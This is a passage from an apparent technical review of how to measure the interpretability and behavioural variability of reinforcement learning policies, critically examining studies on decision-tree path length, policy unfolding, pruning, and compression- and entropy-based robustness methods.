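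The short paths belong to the fitted tree, however, and the tree's predictions matched its network's on only 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. Someone who follows the path correctly will still mispredict the network in the remaining cases. Wu and colleagues also describe path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand, which is well above the seven or so items in the argument from memory. Following a path is less demanding than learning a whole tree, because the reader can forget each test after answering it. But the study's only evidence from people was clinicians' comments on the trees, which doesn't establish 25 as a limit.

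The length of a tree's paths can differ greatly from its size. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) define the complexity of a tree policy as its depth, which is the length of its longest path rather than the average. They prove that every maze with $k$ box-shaped obstacles in $d$ dimensions has an optimal tree policy whose depth grows no faster than $\log k + 2^d$. In two dimensions, they extend the edges of the obstacles into lines that cut the plane into rectangles. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, then selects which corner of that rectangle the agent should head for.

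With 100 obstacles there can be 201 lines in each direction, including one through the goal. Eight tests per direction are enough to find the agent's rectangle among 40,804, and a few more are needed to choose the corner. Each decision takes about twenty tests, but the tree has over 40,000 leaves. Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable. A reader who understands binary search does not need to inspect every leaf, which partly answers the question. But that understanding comes from knowing how the tree was built, and neither depth nor node count measures it.

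The calculation is slightly different for rule lists. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) defines the explanation size of a decision as the total number of predicates in the rules up to and including the one that applies, plus one. The earlier rules count because the reader must see why they did not apply. In the seven-predicate Mountain Car list that Shahnazari and colleagues evolved, the explanation size is 2 when the car is moving right. It is 7 when the car is moving left below position 0.30, where the fourth rule applies. If the car spent half its time in each situation, the average would be 4.5, even though a single test would do the same job as the list. Counting the work per decision therefore still includes redundant rules that the reader has to pass through.

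### Following a path and giving a reason

A path through a decision tree can contain more tests than are needed to explain the decision. Suppose a tree first tests whether condition A holds and pushes left if it doesn't. If A holds, the tree tests condition B, then pushes right if B holds and left if it doesn't. When A holds and B doesn't, the path contains two tests, but "B doesn't hold" is a sufficient reason for the decision, because the tree would then push left whether or not A held.

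*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a path can contain arbitrarily many more features than a logically sufficient explanation needs. Its experiments also found redundant conditions in trees that other algorithms had optimised for size. Average path length therefore reasonably measures the work needed to find the action, but it can greatly overstate how much a person needs to hear to understand why the policy took it. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) explicitly claims only to bound the number of decision steps that the tree executes.

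Some designers deliberately make the explanation of a decision shorter than the computation behind it. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) replaces one large tree with a sequence of smaller ones. The procedure stops at the first tree that gives a positive result and reports only the path through that tree. This shortened the explanations of positive classifications by over 40.8% compared with a classic decision tree, but the computation did not fall by as much because the earlier trees still had to run.

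### Evaluation time in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming had already tried a broader measure of work. Their algorithms breed formulas by recombining and mutating them, and the formulas tend to grow without becoming more accurate, so the usual remedy is to favour short ones. Sambo, Azad and colleagues, in *Time Control or Size Control?*, object that length is a poor guide to what a formula computes. A computer does much more work to evaluate $\sin(x)$ than the longer expression $4x+8x+2x+x+x$, which simplifies to $16x$.

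They proposed using evaluation time, the time a computer takes to run the formula on a set of data. To check that this measured more than length, they generated random formulas of between 10 and 300 symbols from four sets of operations and timed each formula 50 times. Longer formulas took longer, as expected, but the operations mattered too. Formulas with 75 symbols built from sines and cosines took as long as formulas with 175 symbols built from additions and subtractions.

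Sambo and colleagues then adapted four established methods for limiting length to limit time instead. Across five regression problems, the time-limited versions produced more accurate formulas in 17 of 20 comparisons. Two of them also produced shorter and faster formulas in nine of ten comparisons, but the other two produced longer and slower ones in eight of ten.

A later method removed the explicit limit. Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, evaluated up to 50 formulas at once and let each compete for a place in the breeding population as soon as its evaluation finished. Fast formulas could therefore reproduce earlier, but a slow formula could still get in if it was accurate enough. On all six test problems, this method gave more accurate results than either ordinary genetic programming or a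 version with a strict length limit, though the strict limit produced the shortest formulas.

These experiments support using evaluation time to find formulas that predict new data well. They do not show that people find faster formulas easier to read. A person who knows what a sine is may understand $\sin(x)$ at once and struggle with a sum of seventy terms, even if the computer finishes the sum first. Timings are also noisy. Sambo and colleagues reduced the noise by stopping background services, fixing the processor's speed and reserving processors for the experiment, but they warn that memory caches can still distort the timings of very large formulas.

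### Unfolding policies into plain code

Time has an advantage over path length because it applies to networks as well as trees. Differences in software distort raw timings, so Kohler and colleagues remove them by unfolding every policy, rewriting it as plain Python code that carries out one operation after another. They then measure the inference time per step, which stands for the effort of working out one action, and the size of the program in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. These correspond to the two senses of simulatability that Lipton distinguished.

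The linear Mountain Car policy shows what unfolding does. In its usual form, a single call to a library function returns an action and hides all the arithmetic. The unfolded version prints the three sums. With position $p$ and velocity $v$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{left}} &= 0.969\,p - 30.830\,v + 0.575,\\
y_{\text{none}} &= -0.205\,p + 22.592\,v - 0.63,\\
y_{\text{right}} &= -0.763\,p + 8.237\,v + 0.054.
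\end{aligned}$$

The policy then finds the largest sum with two comparisons. For a car at rest at position −0.52, the sums are about 0.07, −0.52 and 0.45, so the policy pushes right. Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons, whereas a tree with one test takes one comparison.

Kohler and colleagues started with networks trained by others and distilled them into linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees and small networks. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several features with a cutoff, whereas an ordinary tree compares a single feature. Counting different sizes separately, there were 15 types of policy. They used three imitation methods, one of which used the weighting from VIPER, on 16 tasks. Training only on states that the original network visits worked worse than also training on states that the new policy visits.

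The result was about 40,000 policies, an unusually large sample for this subject, but they were spread unevenly across tasks. About 35,000 came from eight classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, 5,000 from four simulated robots, and only 400 from four Atari games. The Atari policies received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels.

### Time and size disagree about networks

Without unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements even when they had very different numbers of parameters. After unfolding, the measurements separated large policies from small ones, and trees were faster per decision than networks. Measured by size, however, networks could be simpler than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues conclude that neither type is more interpretable in general and that researchers should report both measures.

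A tree's program follows only one of its paths at each step, so it can be large and still run quickly, whereas a network computes all its weighted sums every time, so a larger network takes longer to run. The size in bytes also depends partly on layout. Kohler and colleagues formatted the programs in Python's standard style, which indents nested code by four spaces per level. If the byte count includes those spaces, a line seven tests deep starts with 28 bytes of indentation, and a deep tree looks larger than its content justifies.

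For each task, they next compared the reward of the best policy of each type with its measured time and size. On both measures, the best trade-off was a network on LunarLander, where the policy must land a small spacecraft, and a tree on Pong. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, while on Pong only policies below a certain complexity solved the game. The Pong result may show that simplicity helps a policy generalise, as Kohler and colleagues suggest, but it could also reflect how well each type learned from the expert. There were also few training runs on the games. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 numbers.

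State size (the number of values in the state) was the best predictor of how complex the policies were. Kohler and colleagues trained a random forest to predict inference time and policy size from seven properties of the task. For inference time, state size had an importance of 80.87, and the length of the expert's episodes was next at 11.39. For policy size, state size had an importance of only 35.52, and several measures of reward had between 14 and 18 each.

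Some of this is built into the policies. A linear policy needs a weight for every state value and action, so it has nine numbers on Mountain Car but would have 3,258 on Seaquest, which has 18 actions. A tree can leave out features it doesn't need. Also, with only 16 tasks, a state size such as 180 or 452 is enough to identify one of them, so the random forest could have used state size partly as a label for the task. The importances show which property helped the forest predict, not what effect adding sensors to a given task would have.

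### Verification time as a proxy

Another way to measure work is to ask how hard it is to answer questions about a policy. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about it belong to an easier class of computational problems. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and three questions about a decision:

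- **Smallest change:** how few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision?
- **Smallest reason:** how few of the inputs are enough to guarantee the decision?
- **Counting:** if some inputs stay fixed, how many settings of the others give a "yes"?

| Question | Diagrams, including trees | One linear rule | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
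| Smallest reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No known algorithm guarantees this for the other entries, and most computer scientists think none exists. Networks are harder than the tree-like diagrams on every question. Diagrams and linear rules are each easier than the other on one question, so whether a tree is simpler than a linear rule depends on what the person wants to know. Finding the *smallest* reason is hard even for the diagrams, although any path in a tree immediately gives a reason.

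These results concern the hardest cases as models grow, and do not predict how long a particular check will take. Kohler and colleagues measured verification times for random queries on small networks. They kept only the queries that ended in a proof that the action could not occur, and found that verification took longer for networks with longer inference times and larger programs. They take this as support for their two proxies.

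The support is limited because the test covered only networks. Time and size rise together in a network, so the result can't show which is the better proxy, or whether either would rank a tree correctly against a network. Verification is also work for a solver, and a policy that a solver can check quickly is valuable whether or not a person can read it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the right notion of interpretability.

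### How far the validation goes

Kohler and colleagues validated the proxies against earlier user studies and did not test any readers themselves. Those studies had found that decision trees are easier to understand than models built from equations, and that models of the same type but different sizes differ in interpretability. Inference time gives the same ranking of trees and networks. Policies of different sizes also get different scores once they are unfolded, although the original versions did not.

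This agreement with the user studies is some evidence for the proxy, because the proxy could have contradicted them, and measurements without unfolding did fail the check on size. But the user studies that ranked trees above equations were about classification models, where each example is independent of the others. Participants didn't have to follow a policy through an episode in which each action changes the next state.

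The check was also easy to pass, because either ranking would have found support in earlier work. Inference time agreed with the user studies that favour trees. Program size sometimes favoured networks, and Kohler and colleagues counted that as agreement with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be clearer than a deep tree. A more demanding test would give readers pairs of policies that the two proxies rank differently and see which proxy predicts the readers' speed and accuracy.

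A more basic reason to run such a test is that operations that are easy for a processor can be hard for a person. A processor multiplies 30.830 by a velocity about as easily as it compares the velocity with zero, but a person working by hand is far slower at the multiplication and makes more mistakes. Unfolding removes differences between software libraries, but the times still reflect what is easy for a processor, so they probably understate the advantage of an ordinary tree over a policy full of weighted sums.

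It is also unclear whether one step is the right unit, because a person supervising a machine may have to work out its actions repeatedly until the episode ends. When Kohler and colleagues added up the inference time over whole episodes, the trade-offs did not change. They note that in tasks such as Acrobot, where a better policy finishes sooner, the total mixes how easy each decision is with how good the policy is at the task. For the maze policies of Mansour and colleagues, multiplying the tree's depth by the number of steps would greatly overstate the work. After the first search through the tree, their agent keeps moving in one direction while a stated condition holds and finds the next leaf in constant time.

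### Rarely used branches can matter most

If a reader's effort depends mainly on the branches a policy uses often, it seems natural to delete the others. Ringer and Tokic tried this in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a 2026 manuscript still under revision. They distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, ran each tree, and counted how often it visited each node. Their algorithm removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, merges neighbouring leaves that now hold the same action, and runs the tree again to measure its return. If the return is too low, the algorithm splits the batch in half and tries each half, until it has isolated the nodes whose removal lowers the return too much.

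The check on return is necessary because, as Ringer and Tokic acknowledge, some rarely visited nodes are crucial. After each cut, the return must be at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{last}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big).$$

Here $R_{\text{last}}$ is the return before the cut, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed in one step, $\Phi$ is an absolute floor, and $\Gamma$ stops the requirement from rising above the original return minus $\Delta$. For a tree that starts at 236.5, an allowed loss of 5% and a floor of 50% would mean that no cut could lower the return by more than about 12 points or take it below 118. The pseudocode in the same manuscript uses the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. A single cut could then take the return from 236.5 to 118, so it matters which version produced the results.

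On LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the landing task with adjustable thrust, the return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. The task counts as solved at a return of 200.

| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ±95.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 | ±110.2 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ±149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ±164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ±91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ±157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ±130.5 |

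The algorithm made the 32-leaf tree by cutting the 116-leaf tree further, yet the smaller tree did much better. Removing one more leaf then lowered the average from 206.4 to 168.2. If visits were a reliable guide to importance, the early cuts would have done little harm and the later ones progressively more.

If the spreads are standard deviations over 100 episodes, the number Kohler and colleagues used, the recovery from 137.9 to 206.4 is between three and four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With only 10 episodes, it would be little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. The rows are also selected from a single sequence of cuts, and the highest and lowest points of a noisy sequence will be far apart.

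Theory gives good reason to expect that visits alone will mislead. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of the original policy and $G(\pi')$ that of the pruned one. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the loss from pruning as

$$G(\pi)-G(\pi') = \sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\,\big[V^{\pi}(s)-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\big].$$

The term in brackets is how much worse the new action is in state $s$ if the original policy takes over afterwards, and $d_{\pi'}(s)$ is a discounted count of visits to that state. If we ignore the discount, a leaf that the policy visits 500 times with a loss of 0.01 per visit contributes 5 to the total loss, while a leaf that it visits twice with a loss of 40 per visit contributes 80. A ranking by visits would remove the second leaf first, even though it contributes more to the loss.

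The formula also uses the visits of the pruned policy. A cut can send the agent into states it used to avoid, where branches that looked useless now matter. Ringer and Tokic therefore recount the visits as pruning proceeds, but each new count still comes from the tree before the next cut. The same effect could help explain the recovery at 32 leaves, since a later cut may remove a branch that was doing harm in the newly visited states. Ringer and Tokic suggest overfitting as the reason pruning sometimes improves the return.

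Ringer and Tokic found that, on most of their tasks, their algorithm did better than cutting the tree at a fixed depth or merging leaves by the purity of their training data. This doesn't show that visit counts help, because the other methods did not check the return after each cut. Removing random nodes under the same check would be a fairer comparison.

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) tested visit frequency more directly. They replaced a policy's action in randomly chosen states with a simple default, "repeat the previous action", and recorded whether each episode still succeeded. A state ranked highly if episodes tended to fail when the default replaced the policy's action there. They then restored the original actions, starting with the highest-ranked states, until the policy regained 90% of its performance. On CartPole, this took 31% of the states,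 which accounted for 22% of the steps. With a random ranking, it took 65% of the states and 69% of the steps.

When Pouget and colleagues counted the steps that still needed the original policy, ranking states by how often they occurred did much worse than their own ranking. Restoring the original policy in a few common states brought back much of the performance, but those states made up most of each episode, so the policy was hardly simpler to follow. In CartPole the pole is usually near the centre, while the decisions that matter most come when it is close to falling.

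Average path length has the same weakness, because it also weights each leaf by its visits. In still air, the two deepest leaves of the drone's tree account for 2% of the steps and contribute only 0.14 to the average of 1.82. If those leaves handle the tilts that could cause a crash, the average barely reflects the part of the policy that a safety inspector most needs to understand. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial remedy for supervised networks. The method divides the inputs into regions that make sense to experts, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and trains the network to be simple within each. An inspector could likewise ask for a separate path length for emergencies, if someone can specify in advance which states count as emergencies.

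## The view that less varied behaviour is more robust

Some researchers use node counts and path lengths to describe the rules inside a policy. Others measure what the policy does when it runs, and they expect a policy with less varied behaviour to lose less return when conditions change.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) begin their argument in *Robust Predictable Control* with how little of its input a policy needs. They give the example of a car that keeps itself in its lane. The camera may supply millions of bits, but steering depends on only the few that give the car's position relative to the lane. If the controller ignores the rest, errors there can't affect the steering. The same reasoning applies to sequences of actions. When a walking robot moves its legs in a fixed rhythm, its behaviour has a short description, and its next action can mostly be predicted from the last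 few. The robot needs little new information from its sensors, so a faulty sensor does less harm.

However, a policy that uses fewer bits of information can be more sensitive to errors in that information. A thermostat that turns the heating fully on below 20 degrees and fully off above 20 uses at most one bit about the temperature. When the room is at 20 degrees, an error of a tenth of a degree can reverse its action. A controller that adjusts the heating smoothly uses more bits, but the same error hardly changes its output.

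The argument also works better for sensor noise than for altered physics. A policy that ignores its sensors is immune to sensor noise, but it can't recover from a push or adjust to a heavier body. For those changes, supporters argue instead that an agent that has learned to manage with little information may keep to safer situations, where it doesn't need to react quickly.

### Four measures of behavioural variability

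Policy complexity, $I(S;A)$, is the mutual information between states and actions, or how many bits about the state the choice of action reveals:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S).$$

The first term is the entropy of the actions over the whole run. The second is the entropy of the actions given the current state, averaged over the states the policy visits. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the second term is zero and the policy complexity equals the entropy of the actions, which is 1 bit for controller A on Mountain Car and about 0.41 bits for controller B.

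Lempel-Ziv compressibility depends on the order of the actions but not on the states. It is the length of the action sequence after a compression program, of the kind used for zip files, has rewritten it as references to earlier parts of the sequence. Trajectory entropy uses both the actions and the states. It is the number of bits needed to describe all the actions in an episode to someone who already has all the states. The fractal dimension ignores the actions and describes how widely the visited states spread out.

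| Measure | What it uses | When it is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy complexity | Each action with the state at the same step | The action probabilities are the same in every state |
| Lempel-Ziv length | The actions in order | The same actions or patterns repeat |
| Trajectory entropy | The whole action sequence, given the whole state sequence | The states determine the actions |
| Fractal dimension | The set of states visited | The agent stands still or retraces a short cycle |

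These measures can place the same policy at opposite ends of their scales. A policy that flips a fair coin between left and right at every step has a policy complexity of zero, because its actions don't depend on the state. Its actions barely compress, because they contain no pattern. Its trajectory entropy depends on the task. If the next state doesn't reveal which way the agent pushed, each step adds 1 bit. In Mountain Car, the change in velocity normally reveals the direction of the push, so the trajectory entropy is close to zero.

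### Compressing a sequence by hand

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) outlines how the program LZ4 compresses a sequence. In simplified form, LZ4 writes a list of entries, each giving how far back to go, how many symbols to copy from there, and which symbol to add afterwards.

The program can describe the 12 actions LRLRLRLRLRLR in three entries. The first L has nothing before it, so the program writes (0, 0, L), which means "copy nothing, then add L". The first R is also new and gives (0, 0, R). From the third symbol onwards, every action repeats the one two places earlier, so the program writes (2, 9, R), which means "go back two places, copy nine symbols, then add R". It can copy nine symbols from a starting pair because the copy can continue into symbols it has just produced. Extending the same pattern to 1,200 actions would still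 take three entries, because only the number of symbols to copy would change.

The sequence LRRLLLRLRRRL also contains six of each action, so its entropy is the same, 1 bit. It needs six entries:

1. (0, 0, L) gives L.
2. (0, 0, R) gives R.
3. (1, 1, L) gives RL.
4. (1, 2, R) gives LLR.
5. (7, 3, R) gives LRRR.
6. (0, 0, L) gives L.

Lempel-Ziv programs find repetition but miss other kinds of order. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) gives the example 1234567891011…, which follows an obvious rule but has no apparent statistical regularity. The paper defines the execution complexity of a policy as the length of the shortest computer program that prints its actions. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers have to use estimates that may be too high, such as those from Lempel-Ziv compression.

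Stefansson and Johansson also prove that, for long enough sequences, execution complexity can't be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each action. This rules out dynamic programming, the usual way to find the best plan one step at a time. The reason can be seen in the hand calculation, where how much complexity another L adds depends on the actions before it. Any training method that rewards compressible behaviour therefore has to take past actions into account.

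### Putting a price on information

Eysenbach and colleagues put the price on observations instead. Their method, Robust Predictable Control (RPC), maximises return within a budget of bits. An encoder network turns each state $s_t$ into a representation $z_t$, from which the policy chooses its action. Another network predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The reward at each step becomes

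$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability that the encoder assigns to the new representation after receiving the new state, $m$ is the probability that the predictor assigned to it beforehand, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per bit. If $\phi$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 1/16, the new state supplied $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the reward falls by $3\lambda$. If $m$ were also 1/2, there would be no penalty.

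The agent can avoid the information penalty by encoding less or by staying in situations where the future is easy to predict. In a simulated driving task, heavily compressed policies overtook fewer cars. In another task, where overtaking was not allowed, they left a larger gap to the car in front. The policy used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, which it avoided by staying more than 30 metres behind.

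Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a policy that loses its sensors completely and continues with the predictor alone. Its expected return is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$ lower than with working sensors, where $C$ is the information budget for the episode and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. With a budget of 0.02, the policy loses at most a tenth of $R_{\max}$. With a budget of 2 or more, it could lose all of $R_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing. One of the policies they tested used 0.3 bits per observation, which exceeds 2 bits after seven observations, so the proof supports the general idea but can't explain the experimental results.

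Those results still favour compression. When Eysenbach and colleagues withheld observations from two simulated runners, every method did about equally well at first, but RPC's return fell less as the share of missing observations grew. On a simulated robot called Ant, policies that used fewer bits did better when the observations contained deliberately harmful errors, the body was heavier or the ground was more slippery. When an attack altered the robot's state, agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

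The changes in mass and friction were much larger than in earlier work, because ordinary policies already coped with smaller ones. Eysenbach and colleagues also concede that policies using few bits often get less reward on the task they were trained on, and they don't claim that compression is the best way to achieve robustness.

### Rewarding compressible actions

Saanum and colleagues moved the charge from observations to actions. Their method, LZ-SAC, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that gives a bonus for acting randomly. LZ-SAC keeps this bonus and adds a penalty for actions that make the recent sequence harder to compress:

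$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\big(\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \delta_t\big), \qquad \delta_t = \mathrm{len}\,g(a_{t-\tau:t-1}) - \mathrm{len}\,g(a_{t-\tau:t}).$$

The function $g$ rounds the last $\tau$ actions to steps of 0.01 and compresses them with LZ4, and $\mathrm{len}$ gives the length of the result. If the latest action adds three units to the compressed length, $\delta_t$ is −3 and the reward falls by $3\alpha$. A related agent, SPAC, replaces LZ4 with a network that learns to predict each action from the previous ones.

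On some tasks, SPAC held certain joints at a constant value throughout the episode and switched others back and forth between two extremes. Both patterns are predictable and therefore compressible, but rapid switching between extremes would be hard on a real motor.

Saanum and colleagues compared the agents on eight simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each. On most tasks LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and often finished with a higher return. They then added noise at seven strengths to the observations on every task except one, which only LZ-SAC had reliably learned. LZ-SAC earned the highest average return at every noise level.

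LZ-SAC also lost slightly more of its return than SAC did, falling to 28% of its noise-free performance while SAC fell to 30%. SPAC lost a smaller share, as did MIRACLE, an older method that penalises policy complexity one action at a time. Saanum and colleagues attribute LZ-SAC's lead partly to robustness from its preference for compressible actions, but these percentages don't support that. LZ-SAC still earned the most in noise, which is a reason to use it to train a controller for a noisy robot, but only weak evidence that compressible behaviour is a sign of robustness.

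Another experiment supports the argument better. Saanum and colleagues let each agent choose its first 15 actions normally, then generated the rest of the episode's actions without observations. On two running tasks, continuing with the actions that made the sequence most compressible by LZ4 earned more reward than drawing actions without regard to earlier ones. Regular actions can evidently keep a runner going for a while without sensors, at least on a flat simulated track where nothing pushes it.

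### Trajectory entropy

You, Wang and Liu object to both approaches in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025). They argue that a policy that uses little information about the state performs worse, and that a model that predicts actions only from past actions makes large errors because it ignores the state. Their method, TERL, penalises trajectory entropy instead.

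Write $a$ for the whole sequence of actions $a_{1:T-1}$, and $z$ for the sequence of state representations $z_{1:T}$ that an encoder network produces. The trajectory entropy is

$$\mathcal H(a\mid z) = -\mathbb E_p\big[\log p(a\mid z)\big],$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the policy's behaviour. Nobody can compute $p(a\mid z)$ directly, so You and colleagues introduce a model $q$ that predicts the actions. Since $\log p$ equals $\log q$ plus $\log(p/q)$,

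$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal H(a\mid z) &= -\mathbb E_p\big[\log q(a\mid z)\big] - \mathbb E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p(a\mid z)}{q(a\mid z)}\right]\\
&= -\mathbb E_p\big[\log q(a\mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\\
&\le -\mathbb E_p\big[\log q(a\mid z)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the true distribution. It is never negative, so leaving it out cannot make the right-hand side smaller, and what remains is an upper bound on the trajectory entropy. The bound gets tighter as the model improves.

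The model predicts one action at a time, from the representations before and after the action and from the previous action:

$$q(a\mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} q_\psi(a_t\mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the penalty splits into one term per step and can go into the reward:

$$r^*_t = r_t + \alpha \log q_\psi(a_t\mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1}).$$

With a discrete set of actions, an action that the model gave a probability of 1/2 would take 1 bit to describe, and one with a probability of 1/8 would take 3 bits. TERL trains the policy, the encoder and the model together. It builds on SAC and keeps the bonus for random actions, so one part of the objective rewards randomness while another penalises actions that are hard to predict.

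It is less clear what the penalty measures. The model receives the representation that follows the action, so it can infer the action from the change in state. In a noise-free simulator, that change will often identify the action almost exactly, and then the true trajectory entropy is close to zero for both regular and erratic policies. The bound then consists mostly of the model's error. In practice, TERL probably penalises actions that are hard for a small network to predict. This is sensible, but the penalty depends on the network used.

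You et al. tested TERL on six simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per task. In separate tests, they changed the robots' mass, added noise to the actions, and added noise to the observations. The table shows how much of its undisturbed return each method kept, as a percentage.

| Change | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass × 0.5 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
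| Mass × 1.5 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Action noise, 0.05 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Action noise, 0.30 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 |
| Observation noise, 0.02 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Observation noise, 0.10 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 77.7 |

(You and colleagues label these figures "performance drops", but their own description of the calculation shows that they are the shares that remained.)

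TERL's clearest advantage over SAC is under changes in mass, where it kept about 6 to 7 percentage points more at the two extremes. The two are much closer under noise. At the strongest noise settings they differ by only about one point, and RPC is slightly ahead of both. The percentages have no error margins, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance.

TERL is a better training method than RPC on these tasks, but the two are about equally robust to action noise. The comparisons in the text look far more impressive because they don't account for how much each method earned without noise. With action noise of 0.30, You and colleagues report a normalised reward of 0.89 for TERL and 0.56 for RPC. Both methods kept about 90% of their noise-free reward, which must therefore have been about 0.99 for TERL and 0.62 for RPC, so nearly all of the gap was there without noise.

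On the one task for which You and colleagues plotted the actions, SAC's were the most erratic of the four methods. Yet SAC kept 89.1% of its return under the strongest action noise, while LZ-SAC kept 68.4%. LZ-SAC had failed almost completely on the two humanoid tasks, so its percentages may mostly reflect the other four tasks, but the result is still the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### The fractal dimension of the visited states

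A robot that walks with exactly the same stride each time returns to the same few states. One whose stride wanders passes through new states all the time. Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference by dividing the space of possible states into boxes with sides of length $d$ and counting the boxes $N(d)$ that the robot enters. The fractal dimension describes how quickly the count grows as the boxes shrink:

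$$D = -\lim_{d\to 0}\frac{\log N(d)}{\log d}.$$

If halving the side of the boxes doubles the count, the dimension is 1, as for a line. If it quadruples the count, the dimension is 2, as for a filled square. Values in between are possible.

A recorded run contains finitely many states, so once the boxes are small enough, every state has its own box, the count stops growing, and the limit is always zero. Gillen and Byl therefore plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the box size and use the slope. Their "lower" estimate is the slope of a line fitted to the whole curve, including the flat parts, and tends to be too low. Their "upper" estimate is the slope of the steepest part and tends to be too high.

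To train for a low dimension, they divide each episode's return by its estimated dimension. An episode with a return of 5,000 and a dimension of 2 therefore scores 2,500, less than one with a return of 4,000 and a dimension of 1, which scores 4,000. They exclude the first 200 steps, in which the robot gets up to speed, and keep the divisor from falling below 1.

With boxes of side 0.01, an ordinary policy for the simulated cheetah, a two-legged runner, needed a separate box for each of 10,000 states. After training with the new objective, five boxes held all 10,000, because the cheetah had settled into a cycle exactly five steps long. That cycle exists only in a simulator without noise. In three of the ten walker runs that used the lower estimate, the policy lost the ability to walk and learned the simpler solution of standing still.

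Gillen and Byl then chose disturbances strong enough to make the ordinary policies fail in about 20% of episodes. An episode counts as a failure if it ends early. The table shows the failure rates after ordinary training and then after training for a low dimension.

| Disturbance | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the actions | 24% → 5% | 19% → 10% | 28% → 3% |
| Noise on the observations | 20% → 2% | 20% → 25% | 18% → 10% |
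| Random pushes | 21% → 3% | 17% → 10% | 20% → 0% |

Eight of the nine rates fell, several by a lot, which makes this the strongest result for the view so far. But the average return without disturbances also fell, by 9% for the cheetah, 15% for the hopper (a one-legged robot) and 19% for the walker. Return in these tasks depends mainly on speed, and a slower robot may be harder to knock over. The failure rate also doesn't separate robots that walk through a push from robots that were standing still all along, and it is unclear whether the walker's figures include runs in which it had stopped walking.

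The hopper's results are also hard to explain by dimension. Training reduced its dimension from 1.62 to 1.13 in a noise-free simulator, but with a little noise the trained hopper's dimension was 1.67, compared with 1.63 for the ordinary one. The trained hopper still fell less often than the ordinary one when pushed.

In a follow-up, *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gillen and Byl (2020) mapped every state that a hopper can reach when pushed. They started from its normal gait, applied each of 25 pushes at the top of a hop, and recorded its state at the top of the next hop. They then repeated the process from every new state. When they divided the state space into boxes of side 0.1, ordinary hoppers reached 2,975 boxes on average. Adding noise during training reduced this to 2,133, training for a low dimension reduced it to 684, and doing both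 reduced it to 297.

A short list of reachable states makes it possible to analyse the policy, whether or not the robot is more robust. Gillen and Byl turned the list into a table of transition probabilities and used it to estimate that the robot would take 110 hops before falling, compared with an average of 85 in 2,500 simulated runs. They did not report a comparable figure for an ordinary hopper, so the follow-up shows that these hoppers stay within a smaller set of states, but not whether they stay up for longer.

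### Whether variability predicts robustness in finished policies

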